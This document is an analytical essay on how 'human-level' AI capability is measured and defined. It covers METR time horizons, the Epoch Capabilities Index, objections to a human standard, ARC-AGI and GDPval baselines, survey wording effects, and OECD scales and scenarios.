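Ord points out that AI systems fail at some tasks people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and quickly do others that would take a person extremely long. The time a task takes people therefore can't account for every improvement in AI, and its usefulness depends on the kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but they cite two cases where it does worse: METR's own attempt to repeat the analysis on video understanding, where human time had little to do with AI success, and a 2026 study that found a similarly weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant work.

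Even in software, difficulty for AI doesn't rise uniformly with the time a task takes humans. METR assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape of the relationship and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The correction matters most for systems of the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

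They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of how able the systems were at these tasks, though the minutes on its vertical axis are less reliable.

Longer tasks may be harder because they need deeper thought, or only because they offer more chances to make a mistake, as with the ten additions. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and use of tools. The first two concern getting through a long job without failing. That is valuable, but a ten-hour horizon may not be evidence that a model can produce insights that would take a person ten hours to reach.

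### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both methods so far need a rating for each task, based on a rubric or on how long the task takes. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a scale that needs no such ratings. Models count as more capable if they do well on difficult benchmarks, and benchmarks count as more difficult if capable models do badly on them.

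This sounds circular, but one can solve for both at once, as chess federations do when they rate players by their results against one another. Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

which is 50% when *C* equals *D*. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models well over a narrow range of capability and poorly outside it.

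Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and model M scores 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, M is 2 units above the easy benchmark and 1 unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 3 units apart. Model A was run only on the easy benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark. Model B was run only on the hard benchmark and scored 27%, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark and therefore 2 units above the easy one. B is 1 unit ahead of A, although its score is much lower. Epoch applies this reasoning to 41 benchmarks, which lets it compare models released years apart even after the older benchmarks have become too easy.

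The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch sets them by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). GPT-5's higher score does not make it 15% more capable, just as 15 degrees Celsius is not 15% warmer than 13 degrees.

Differences are more meaningful, provided that the statistical model is right. A ten-point gap then changes the log-odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount anywhere on the scale, and in this sense the steps are equal. But this equality comes from the formula. If Epoch relabelled every capability *C* as e^*C* and rewrote the formula to match, all the predicted scores would stay the same, but the equal gaps would become unequal. Researchers can use the data to test whether curves of this one shape fit all the benchmarks along a single line. If the curves fit, the index can reasonably be treated as an interval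 scale; otherwise, it is at best an ordering.

People are one case where a single scale clearly fails. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most humans get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, while many models do the reverse. Giving humans and models one score each can't reproduce both orderings, so the post replaces the single-number index with four axes. The single-number index can still rank language models against one another, but it can't show when they reach human level.

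The Policy Lab objects that every score can change when Epoch adds models or benchmarks to the index. Forecasts about the index therefore need to name an edition, as do forecasts about a living benchmark.

### Rates of change, and the abilities left out

All three methods allow claims about the speed of progress that five written levels can't support. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Epoch's index, found that estimated capability rose linearly over time, although its model used no dates. METR's horizons grow exponentially. These findings are compatible because the logarithm of an exponentially growing quantity rises linearly, so whether AI progress looks steady or explosive depends partly on the units.

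Extending such a trend line is riskier than fitting it. Kwa and colleagues calculated in 2025 that, if the trend carried over to real work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A month is about 170 working hours, two and a half doublings beyond METR's longest task. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for longer tasks. Horizons could jump from days to months with little real improvement if difficulty flattens again, or stall while systems keep improving if it rises steeply.

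One drawback of all this measurement is that a profile of 18 decimals is harder to picture than an hour of human work. Epoch itself says an index value is an abstract number on its own. It publishes a chart that converts each value into expected benchmark scores, which helps people who know the benchmarks.

The greater weakness of these scales is that they leave out many kinds of task. METR's tasks are software tasks that a program can mark. Epoch's benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. Zhou and colleagues use text alone, and had only around 300 questions to estimate how well models understand other minds. None of the three can place a robot that helps someone get dressed, or a system that calms an angry customer face to face. Nguyen and Fithian would like a similar scale for robotics, but they suspect that human time may be the wrong measure there.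 The few seconds a person takes to fold a shirt are almost no guide to how hard the task is for a machine.

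## Whether "human level" is a definite standard

Every scale described so far compares AI with people at some point, even if only by timing engineers at work. Some researchers think this comparison has no definite meaning. They argue that people differ too much to provide a standard, or that human abilities are an odd thing to measure machines against.

### The case against a human standard

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level intelligence" can't define AGI for two reasons. First, people vary in ability, culture, education and access to tools, and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine different abilities, or how much time and computing power each side may use. Second, human competence suits a fairly narrow range of situations and isn't general in any formal sense. People fail at huge sums that are trivial for a computer, and they understand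 hints and half-finished sentences mainly because they have spent their lives among other speakers. Majumdar concludes that "human level" is only a "sociological comparison" and can't support a theory.

Much of the paper makes the correct but not very surprising point that whether a system counts as AGI depends on the tasks, as does its rating on the "Levels of AGI" grid. Anyone who claims that a system is AGI therefore has to specify the tasks, how often each one comes up, the measure of success and the resources the system may use.

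The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can overturn the verdict, which would be much more damaging. But its proof covers only changes larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Suppose a system may fail 10% of tasks and still pass, and it currently fails 4%. To change the verdict, testers would have to replace about 6% of the mix with tasks that the system fails. A tiny change is enough only if the system is already very close to the limit.

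Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects to the idea of generality itself. On a podcast reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that "general intelligence" is just a name for human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. People are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible lines of play in memory. Computers mastered calculus decades ago, but robots still can't do what any cat can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops the chess example. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the greatest player of all time, but he is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better.

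Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argued that the brain is roughly a Turing machine, an idealised computer, and that such a machine could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

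LeCun may well be right about the word "general", but his point has little bearing on whether "human level" is a definite standard. The remark about Carlsen depends on human standards in chess being clear enough for us to say that he meets them. Even if people are specialists, we can still ask when machines will be able to do what these specialists do.

A related complaint is that the human level is "an arbitrary point", as Ben Goertzel, one of the first researchers to take up the idea of AGI, calls it in a quotation in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026). But an arbitrary point can still be precise, as the length of a metre is. The human level also matters to people in practice, because it is roughly where a machine could take over their work.

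Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Their definition still uses human performance as a bar, and someone has to decide which tasks are important. They criticise OpenAI's charter definition because testers would need an ever-growing set of tasks to check it, but checking "anything important" seems to have much the same problem.

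### Skill and the ability to learn

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, raises a different objection, about what a score means. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its programmers may have done most of the thinking. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can reach any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person and a machine with the same score may therefore differ greatly in how well they would cope with a new task.

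He proposes to measure intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The measure covers a stated range of tasks and takes three other things into account:

- *priors*, the knowledge the system has before it starts learning;
- *experience*, the practice or data it receives;
- *generalisation difficulty*, which is greater when the task differs more from that experience.

Roughly, Chollet's measure gives a system more credit for reaching a given level of skill if the generalisation difficulty is high, and less if the system needed a lot of prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and learn to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after 2 million. A scale of skill would put them at the same level, but Chollet's measure would put the faster learner far ahead.

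This is an objection to comparing skills, not to using people as a standard. Chollet calls what he wants to measure "human-like general intelligence", and his puzzles assume only basic knowledge that people have very early in life, such as that objects continue to exist. He also accepts that skill is the right measure when a system's whole purpose is to do a particular task. An employer who wants software to check invoices has little reason to care how many invoices it saw in training, unless the business changes every month. A scale that includes learning unfamiliar tasks, as "Levels of AGI" recommends, at least partly accounts for this, although it may not record how much practice the system needed.

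### A destination with vague borders

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving made a comparison in June 2026 that answers much of the sceptics' case. A region with vague borders can still be a clear destination for someone far away, and disputes about where it begins grow as the traveller approaches. Someone driving from Hamburg to the Alps knows to head south without having decided whether the foothills count, a question that comes up only after several hours on the road.

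Majumdar's result about small changes fits this picture, because such changes affect only a system that is near the limit. The debate in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, fits it too. Musser found one researcher who dated AGI to the first large language models and others who thought current systems still lacked something essential. Ten years earlier, people whose definitions differed just as much could all have agreed that AGI hadn't arrived.

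Comparing AI with humans is more useful for judging whether AI is moving toward human level than for judging how far it has to go. Forecasters who give a date for human-level AI have to say what level of performance they mean. If "human level" covers a wide range, AI might enter that range decades before it reaches the top. Forecasters can narrow the range by stating whose performance counts and under what conditions.

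### Which people count

Suppose researchers test how well an AI system finds problems in rental contracts. They plant 40 problems in each contract and get these results, which are invented for illustration.

| | Problems found, on average | Cost per contract |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 8 | – |
| AI system | 26 | $3 |
| Median property lawyer | 30 | $300 |
| Three such lawyers working together | 36 | $900 |
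| Best lawyer in the sample | 38 | $900 |

The system is far above human level if "human" means the median adult, and below it if "human" means the median specialist lawyer. Both results are equally correct. The comparison with adults is useful for tenants who would otherwise read the contract themselves, and the comparison with lawyers is useful for tenants who can afford to hire a lawyer.

A scale can even switch between these groups without notice. The OECD lists as a limitation that some of its indicators compare AI with average human performance and others with expert performance, and it plans either to make them consistent or to vary them deliberately. The examples for level 5, the top level, suggest how large the difference may be. Nearly any adult can help someone get dressed, a level 5 task in manipulation, but very few could write an international bestseller, the level 5 example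 in creativity. A system as capable as a typical adult in every domain would therefore reach the top of some OECD scales and not others.

The choice between one person and a group also matters, as the human results on ARC-AGI-2 show. Each puzzle has a few examples in which an unstated rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in a conference room, up to 34 at a time. Each person worked alone on candidate puzzles for 90 minutes. The results support at least four different "human scores".

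| What the figure counts | Human score |
|---|---|
| Successful attempts at all candidate puzzles | 62% |
| Successful attempts at the puzzles in the final test | 66% |
| The same, averaged puzzle by puzzle | 75% |
| Puzzles in the final test that at least two people solved | 100% |

An AI system that scored 70% would be above human level by the first two counts and below it by the others. The 62% is probably a bit low as a measure of ability, because it counts as an attempt any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds. Chollet and colleagues guaranteed the 100% by keeping only puzzles that at least two people had solved. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) likewise describes its environments as 100% solvable by humans because at least two of ten testers solved each one.

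A group can score perfectly even if its members' individual scores are ordinary. If ten people each independently had a 66% chance of solving a puzzle, at least two of them would solve it more than 99.9% of the time. Pooling answers can help stronger individuals too. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tested the private puzzles of the original ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98% individually but together solved every puzzle.

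Machines also do better in groups. The best program in the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the programs entered solved 49% between them. Comparing the best program with a group of people, or all the programs together with one person, would have favored the group.

The "100%" is still useful for its original purpose of showing that the puzzles are fair and don't require special training, but it isn't a typical person's score and may not be any person's.

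Chollet and colleagues asked participants about their occupation and their experience with technology, programming, mathematics and puzzles, among other things, and found no clear relationship between any of the answers and performance. A reference group made up only of programmers would probably have produced a similar baseline. In the contract example, by contrast, using only lawyers nearly quadruples the baseline. So the choice between average and skilled adults matters most for work that people train for.

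GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, uses professional work as its standard. Expert graders compared AI outputs with those of experienced professionals on the same job tasks. They rated 47.6% of the outputs from Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, as good as or better than the professional's. This is just short of parity, because two equally good workers would each match or beat the other at least half the time, and more often if there are ties. With ties on 10% of tasks, for example, parity would be 55%.

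Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore slightly worse than the professionals at these tasks, but well above the average adult, who couldn't do most of them at all. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting that its own GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on about 71% of the tasks. This means GPT-5.2 won more comparisons than it lost, unless more than about 40% were ties. Neither result places a model at a particular percentile among professionals, because graders would need to compare the model with many people on each task to find that.

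### Time, tools, attempts and quality

A lawyer will find fewer problems in a contract in ten minutes than in two hours, and AI systems also tend to do better with more computing time. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles with one computing budget and 88% with a much larger one. Chollet and colleagues write that it was the first system to exceed the nominal human baseline. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% at its medium setting. In 2025, the claim that "o3 has reached human level on ARC-AGI" was therefore true of the preview but not of the released version.

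The standard also depends on which tools people may use. DeepMind's procedure gives people the same tools as the system. If people could use any tool, they could use the AI system itself. The median adult could then give the contract to the system and find 26 problems, and no AI system could do better than a person with access to it. A standard that lets people use the latest AI will therefore keep rising as AI improves. Forecasters who want a fixed target should list the permitted tools or set a cut-off date, for example by allowing only software available in 2020.

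Another choice is the number of attempts. If a system has a 50% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time and on all five 3% of the time. In practice the two figures are usually closer together, because systems tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others, as METR's data showed.

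Allowing several attempts is reasonable when someone can easily recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run five versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a tenant with five different lists of problems in a contract may not know which to trust. The same rule should apply to people and AI systems. When Chollet and colleagues selected puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, for example, they counted solutions that people found within their first two attempts.

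A good average can also include rare but serious failures. If the system in the contract example finds 27 problems in 19 contracts out of 20 and only 7 in the other one, its average is still 26. A property lawyer who missed 33 of 40 problems in every twentieth contract would soon lose their job, despite having the same average. For work like this, it makes more sense to compare the worst 5% of results, or to require a minimum on every contract.

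Finally, someone must decide how good the work has to be. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate of AI models rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. To count as a success, the work had to be of "minimally sufficient quality". GDPval's graders asked whether the AI's work was at least as good as a professional's, which is usually a harder standard to meet. A report can be good enough to send to a client and still be clearly worse than the one an experienced consultant would have written.

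Mertens and colleagues expect AI to reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030 if it keeps improving at the recent rate. That would greatly change office work, but it would not show that AI had matched the typical professional, let alone the best.

### When cost counts

The AI system in the contract example finds fewer problems than the median lawyer, but it costs a hundredth as much. The system is clearly better for a tenants' charity with $3,000 and 100 contracts to check. The charity could pay lawyers to read ten of the contracts and find about 300 problems, or it could run all 100 through the system for $300 and find about 2,600.

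For a single tenant, the answer depends on how much a missed problem costs. The lawyer misses 10 problems on average and the system misses 14. If each missed problem costs the tenant *x* dollars, the total cost is 300 + 10*x* with the lawyer and 3 + 14*x* with the system. These are equal when *x* is about $74, so the tenant should use the system if *x* is lower than that and the lawyer if it is higher.

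Cost can also count against AI. The o3 preview was more accurate than the human baseline but far below it in accuracy per dollar. Chollet and colleagues paid their participants $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each correct task, or roughly $12 to $14 per solution. The preview cost an estimated $200 per puzzle with the smaller computing budget and $20,000 with the larger one. Allowing for the puzzles it got wrong, each correct solution cost about 20 times as much as a human one with the smaller budget and 1,700 times as much with the larger. The people also worked on a harder set of puzzles, so the real gap was probably larger.

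These prices apply to one preview model in late 2024. A cost comparison can become outdated much faster than a comparison of ability, because the price of running a model can fall while the model stays the same. If a definition of human-level AI includes cost, a system might fail to meet it one year and meet it the next without any improvement in its answers.

### What wording does to forecasts

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about the future since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, whose participants had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts has long asked about human-level AI in two ways. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can do every task without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is the point when, for any occupation, machines *could be built*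 to do the work better and more cheaply than humans.

The researchers' answers to these questions are 56 years apart. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest results, they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and of automating every occupation by 2098. Both questions were in the same survey, so its limitations don't explain the gap. Other respondents might have given different dates, since only about 10% of the invited researchers replied and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also date from December 2024, although the results appeared only in September 2026.

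The gap is especially strange because an occupation consists of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be possible to automate every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. The researchers' date for all tasks moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, so the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" changed the forecast about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did.

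The 2023 survey had the same pattern, with a smaller gap for the early dates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, ten years apart. The dates for a 50% chance are 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart.

Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so hardly anyone had to notice the inconsistency. The survey team doesn't know what caused the gap. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi quotes the team's comment on the 2023 results that the difference would seem to be a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event. He suggests that respondents may have expected people to keep AI out of at least one job.

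That may be part of the answer, but the question was whether machines could be built to do the work, not whether anyone would be allowed to use them. Specialists seem to add that condition too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which isn't part of AI Impacts' definition. "Every occupation" may also have made people think of priests, athletes and nannies, and "every task" of things AI was already learning to do.

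AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines answers to a question about automating all tasks with answers to one about automating all occupations. The median expert gives a 20% chance of either happening by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling the answers makes sense if all the respondents had the same event in mind, but otherwise the combined dates aren't a forecast of either event.

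The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), defines AGI more precisely. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), AI must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation to count as AGI. This definition specifies a reference group and excludes most manual work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, so the chance must reach 50% later than that.

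The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about AGI, both based on specific tests. The first concerns "weakly general" AI. The second, about the "first general AI system", requires more, including a robot that can assemble a model car. In late July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Central date |
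|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | pass a fixed set of tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | pass harder tests, some with a robot | 2032 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
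| AI Impacts, all occupations | do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | 2098 |

Wording explains only part of this 70-year range, because different people made the forecasts and the AI Impacts answers are well over a year older than the rest. The cleanest comparison is between the two AI Impacts questions, which similar people answered in the same survey. Still, some definitions are clearly harder to meet than others. The AI system in the contract example would fail both AI Impacts definitions if the workers in question are property lawyers, since it is cheaper than they are but not better. It would also fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, even if it outperformed professionals in every other occupation.

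The Metaculus questions should be the easiest to settle, because they name the tests and don't require finding a 90th percentile. They are also the easiest to satisfy without matching people at ordinary work, since a system could pass every listed test and still miss a third of the problems in a contract.

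## From a profile across domains to one verdict

To define "human level" in one domain, it is enough to state whose performance counts and under what conditions. But a system has ratings in several domains, and a minister or forecaster usually wants a single answer. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for combining the ratings, and four such rules are common.

| Rule | The system is at human level if | Does an ordinal scale permit it? |
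|---|---|---|
| Minimum | its lowest rating is at human level | yes |
| Majority | more than half of its ratings are at human level | yes |
| Median | its middle rating is at human level | yes, with an odd number of domains |
| Weighted sum | its ratings, each multiplied by a weight, add up to a set total | no |

The minimum and majority rules only check whether each rating is at human level, so renumbering the levels can't change the verdict, even if every domain gets its own numbers. The same is true of the median when the number of domains is odd, and the median and majority rules then always agree. With nine domains, for example, the median is the fifth-lowest rating, which is at human level exactly when at least five domains are. With an even number of domains, using the lower of the two middle ratings avoids averaging them.

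Comparing two systems' medians was a problem earlier because level 3 in language and level 3 in vision may not be equally high. That matters less here, at least on the OECD's scales, because level 5 means full human ability in every domain, though the intermediate levels have no such shared meaning.

A weighted sum assumes that the steps within each domain are equal and that a step in one domain can make up for a step in another. An ordinal scale does not justify these assumptions, but it does permit giving each domain a weight and adding up the weights of the domains at human level. This method needs no step sizes, though someone still has to defend the weights. An ordinal scale also permits both the minimum and the majority, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

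### The OECD's scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's nine scales to describe what AI might be able to do by the end of the decade. The working paper, which doesn't represent the OECD's official views, has four main scenarios.

- In *Progress Stalls*, the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025.
- In *Progress Slows*, AI can quickly do well-defined computer tasks that would take a person hours or days.
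- In *Progress Continues*, AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month, provided that the work is entirely digital.
- In *Progress Accelerates*, AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities, while robots still mostly lag behind.

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities to these scenarios. Using information up to October 2025, they could not rule out any of the four. They also describe variants of each scenario, including two variants of Progress Accelerates, AGI and superintelligence, that they call speculative.

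| Domain | Progress Accelerates | AGI variant | Superintelligence variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Social interaction | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Problem solving | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Creativity | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Vision | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| Manipulation | 4 | 5 | 5 |
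| Robotic intelligence | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Lowest rating** | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| **Median** | 5 | 5 | above 5 |
| **Domains at level 5 or higher** | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Progress Accelerates is at human level by the median and majority rules but not by the minimum rule. Two people could therefore agree on all nine ratings and still disagree about whether human-level AI had arrived. Their whole disagreement would be about robots, which on the manipulation scale means the difference between a robot that can unload a dishwasher and one that can help a person get dressed.

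The choice of rule also matters for the other scenarios. From Progress Stalls to Progress Accelerates, the medians are 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the lowest ratings are 2, 2, 3 and 4. None of the four main scenarios reaches human level under the minimum rule.

Hobbs and colleagues use different rules for AGI and superintelligence. Their AGI variant requires AI to be at least as capable as humans on *each* indicator, which is the minimum rule. But they describe superintelligence as exceeding the most capable humans across "most or all tasks", and its two physical ratings are no higher than AGI's. The profile in the right-hand column wouldn't qualify as superintelligence if the minimum rule applied there too and every rating had to be above 5.

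### Whether physical ability belongs in AGI

Published definitions differ on whether AGI includes physical skills. Morris et al. and Hendrycks et al. leave them out, while the OECD includes them, and Metaculus requires a robot for its "first general AI system".

There is a good case for leaving physical tasks out of the definition of AGI. A person who loses the use of both hands doesn't become less intelligent, and a robot may drop a plate only because its grippers are clumsy. AI could also transform office work and science long before robots can dress people. If the definition requires physical tasks, a government could think AGI is still a decade away when most of the effects it was worried about have already happened.

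However, hardware is only part of what holds robots back. Hobbs and colleagues list too little high-quality data, skills that fail in new surroundings, limited causal reasoning and trouble with long sequences of actions. Most of these are problems of learning and reasoning. A system that can explain in words why a stack of plates will fall but keeps pulling out the bottom one doesn't fully understand how stacked plates behave.

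Letting a person operate the same robot by remote control could separate the two kinds of failure. If the person can dress a patient using the robot's cameras and grippers and the AI can't, the AI is missing a mental ability. If both fail, the hardware may be the cause.

The OECD's domains also don't divide neatly into mental and physical ones. The top level in social interaction requires a body, so dropping the two physical scales doesn't remove that requirement from the standard. Hobbs and colleagues expect social interaction in person to be particularly hard for AI, yet Progress Accelerates has social interaction at 5 and robotic intelligence at 4. This is possible, but it would take a robot that could socialize at a party as well as people do and still be worse than them at getting around and acting independently.

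It seems best to give two verdicts, one with the physical domains and one without. A forecast about accountants can then use the narrower verdict, and a forecast about nurses can use the broader one.

### Above level 5

The OECD built its scales to describe progress up to full human equivalence, so it had no reason to describe anything higher. A rating of "above 5" therefore shows that a system has exceeded the top level, but not what it can do. A panel couldn't use that rating to rank two systems that are both above the top level, or to decide how large an advantage over people is enough.

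Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could surpass people. *Quantitative* superiority means doing intellectual tasks that people can do, but faster, on a larger scale or more accurately, such as checking a million contracts overnight with fewer mistakes than lawyers would make. *Qualitative* superiority means doing kinds of tasks that people can't currently do at all, which may include finding a proof that no mathematician could ever follow.

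In their superintelligence variant, either kind of superiority would be enough. This fits poorly with the original OECD scales, which give no extra credit for doing a human task faster or more accurately. The contract checker would stay at level 5 on those scales.

It also makes the border between two of their profiles hard to find. In Progress Accelerates, AI already outclasses experts in almost all forms of reasoning and completes digital tasks much faster than people do. Its problem-solving rating is 5 rather than "above 5", even though that description sounds like quantitative superiority. A forecaster who predicts superintelligence on this scale would first need to write the missing descriptor.

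### What a system can lack and still score 90%

The ten-domain definition of AGI gives each domain 10% of the total. A system with full marks in nine domains and no marks in long-term memory storage therefore scores 90%, even though it forgets every conversation afterwards.

Raising the pass mark helps. With *K* equally weighted domains and a pass mark of *T*, a system that passes must have at least this share of the marks in every domain:

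1 − *K*(1 − *T*).

With ten equally weighted domains, a system that gets full marks in nine still needs a minimum score in the tenth. That minimum is zero if the pass mark is 90%, 50% if it is 95%, and 90% if it is 99%. A forecast of a total score above 95%, such as Khoja's, therefore requires a score above 50% in memory. As the pass mark approaches 100%, the sum rule approaches the minimum rule, because a system needs nearly full marks in every domain.

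Percentages work less well on the OECD's scales, because their levels have no true zero. The ratings in Progress Accelerates add up to 43 out of 45, or 95.6%. If the OECD had numbered its levels from 0 to 4, the same profile would total 34 out of 36, or 94.4%. With a pass mark of 95%, the system would be at human level under the first numbering and below it under the second. Even scales with equal steps would have this problem.

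### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The case for a sum is that people make up for their weaknesses. Someone with a poor memory keeps a diary, and someone who is bad at arithmetic uses a calculator. Requiring above-median performance in every faculty would also be strange, because most people would fall short of "human level". The earlier calculation showed that with correlations of 0.5 between faculties, only about one person in eleven would beat the median in all ten.

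AI systems may be able to compensate too. In Progress Continues, AI still can't learn continuously as people do, but it makes up for this by handling very long texts, storing key facts in databases and being retrained regularly. Its rating for knowledge, learning and memory is 4. If these methods let a system do everything that memory lets a person do, an employer has little reason to care about the difference.

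The case against combining levels into one score is that some work needs several abilities at once, and extra skill in one doesn't make up for a lack of another. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* gives the example of a teacher who adapts lessons to different students. The OECD tentatively judges that the task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving, which add up to 14. A system at level 5 in language, 4 in social interaction and 5 in problem solving also totals 14, but it would misjudge which students were confused and which were just bored.

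Something similar happens when a job has several steps that must all go right. Suppose a system succeeds 99% of the time at understanding a client's request, 99% at drafting a reply and 10% at remembering what it promised the client last month. Its average success rate is 69%, but if the steps are independent, it gets the whole job right only about 10% of the time.

A missing ability can also weaken others. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant of Progress Continues called "Forgetful AI", in which the same workarounds for memory fail. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory falls from 4 to 3, as does the rating for problem solving. Social interaction falls from 3 to 2, because it is hard to interact well with people without remembering them. These systems can do multi-step tasks and useful creative work, but they tend to fail when they have to retain something that wasn't in their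 training data. Adding up the ratings would show a loss of 3 points out of 33, which seems far too small for a system that can't learn a new job.

Whether a strength can make up for a weakness depends on the task, and for memory in AI the question is still partly open. Using the sum means assuming that strengths always compensate for weaknesses at a fixed rate, and using the minimum means assuming that they never do. The minimum is safer for a claim that AI can do *everything* people do, because a single job it can't do makes the claim false. It is too strict for a claim that AI can do most jobs, which would be better tested by looking at the jobs themselves.

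### The AI Capability Gap index

In 2025, the OECD's *Policy use cases* proposed asking people who know an occupation what level it needs on each of the nine scales, then using AI and statistics to extend their answers to other occupations. If AI had every ability that a job needs, full automation would be possible. If it had only some, people and AI might share the work.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, published in May 2026, expresses the comparison as a number, the AI Capability Gap index. A low value means AI's capabilities are close to what an occupation needs. The index covers about 900 occupations, according to Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* The table combines its figures with those in Il Foglio's *In Italia c’è tanta paura per le conseguenze dell’AI ma poco utilizzo* (2026).

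| Occupations | Gap index |
|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 0.8 |
| Production | 2.0 |
| Food preparation and serving | 2.5 |
| Sales | 2.6 |
| Arts, sport and media | 4.2 |
| Management | 5.5 |
| Health professionals | 5.7 |
| Education | 5.8 |
| Legal | 5.8 |
| Community and social services | 6.4 |

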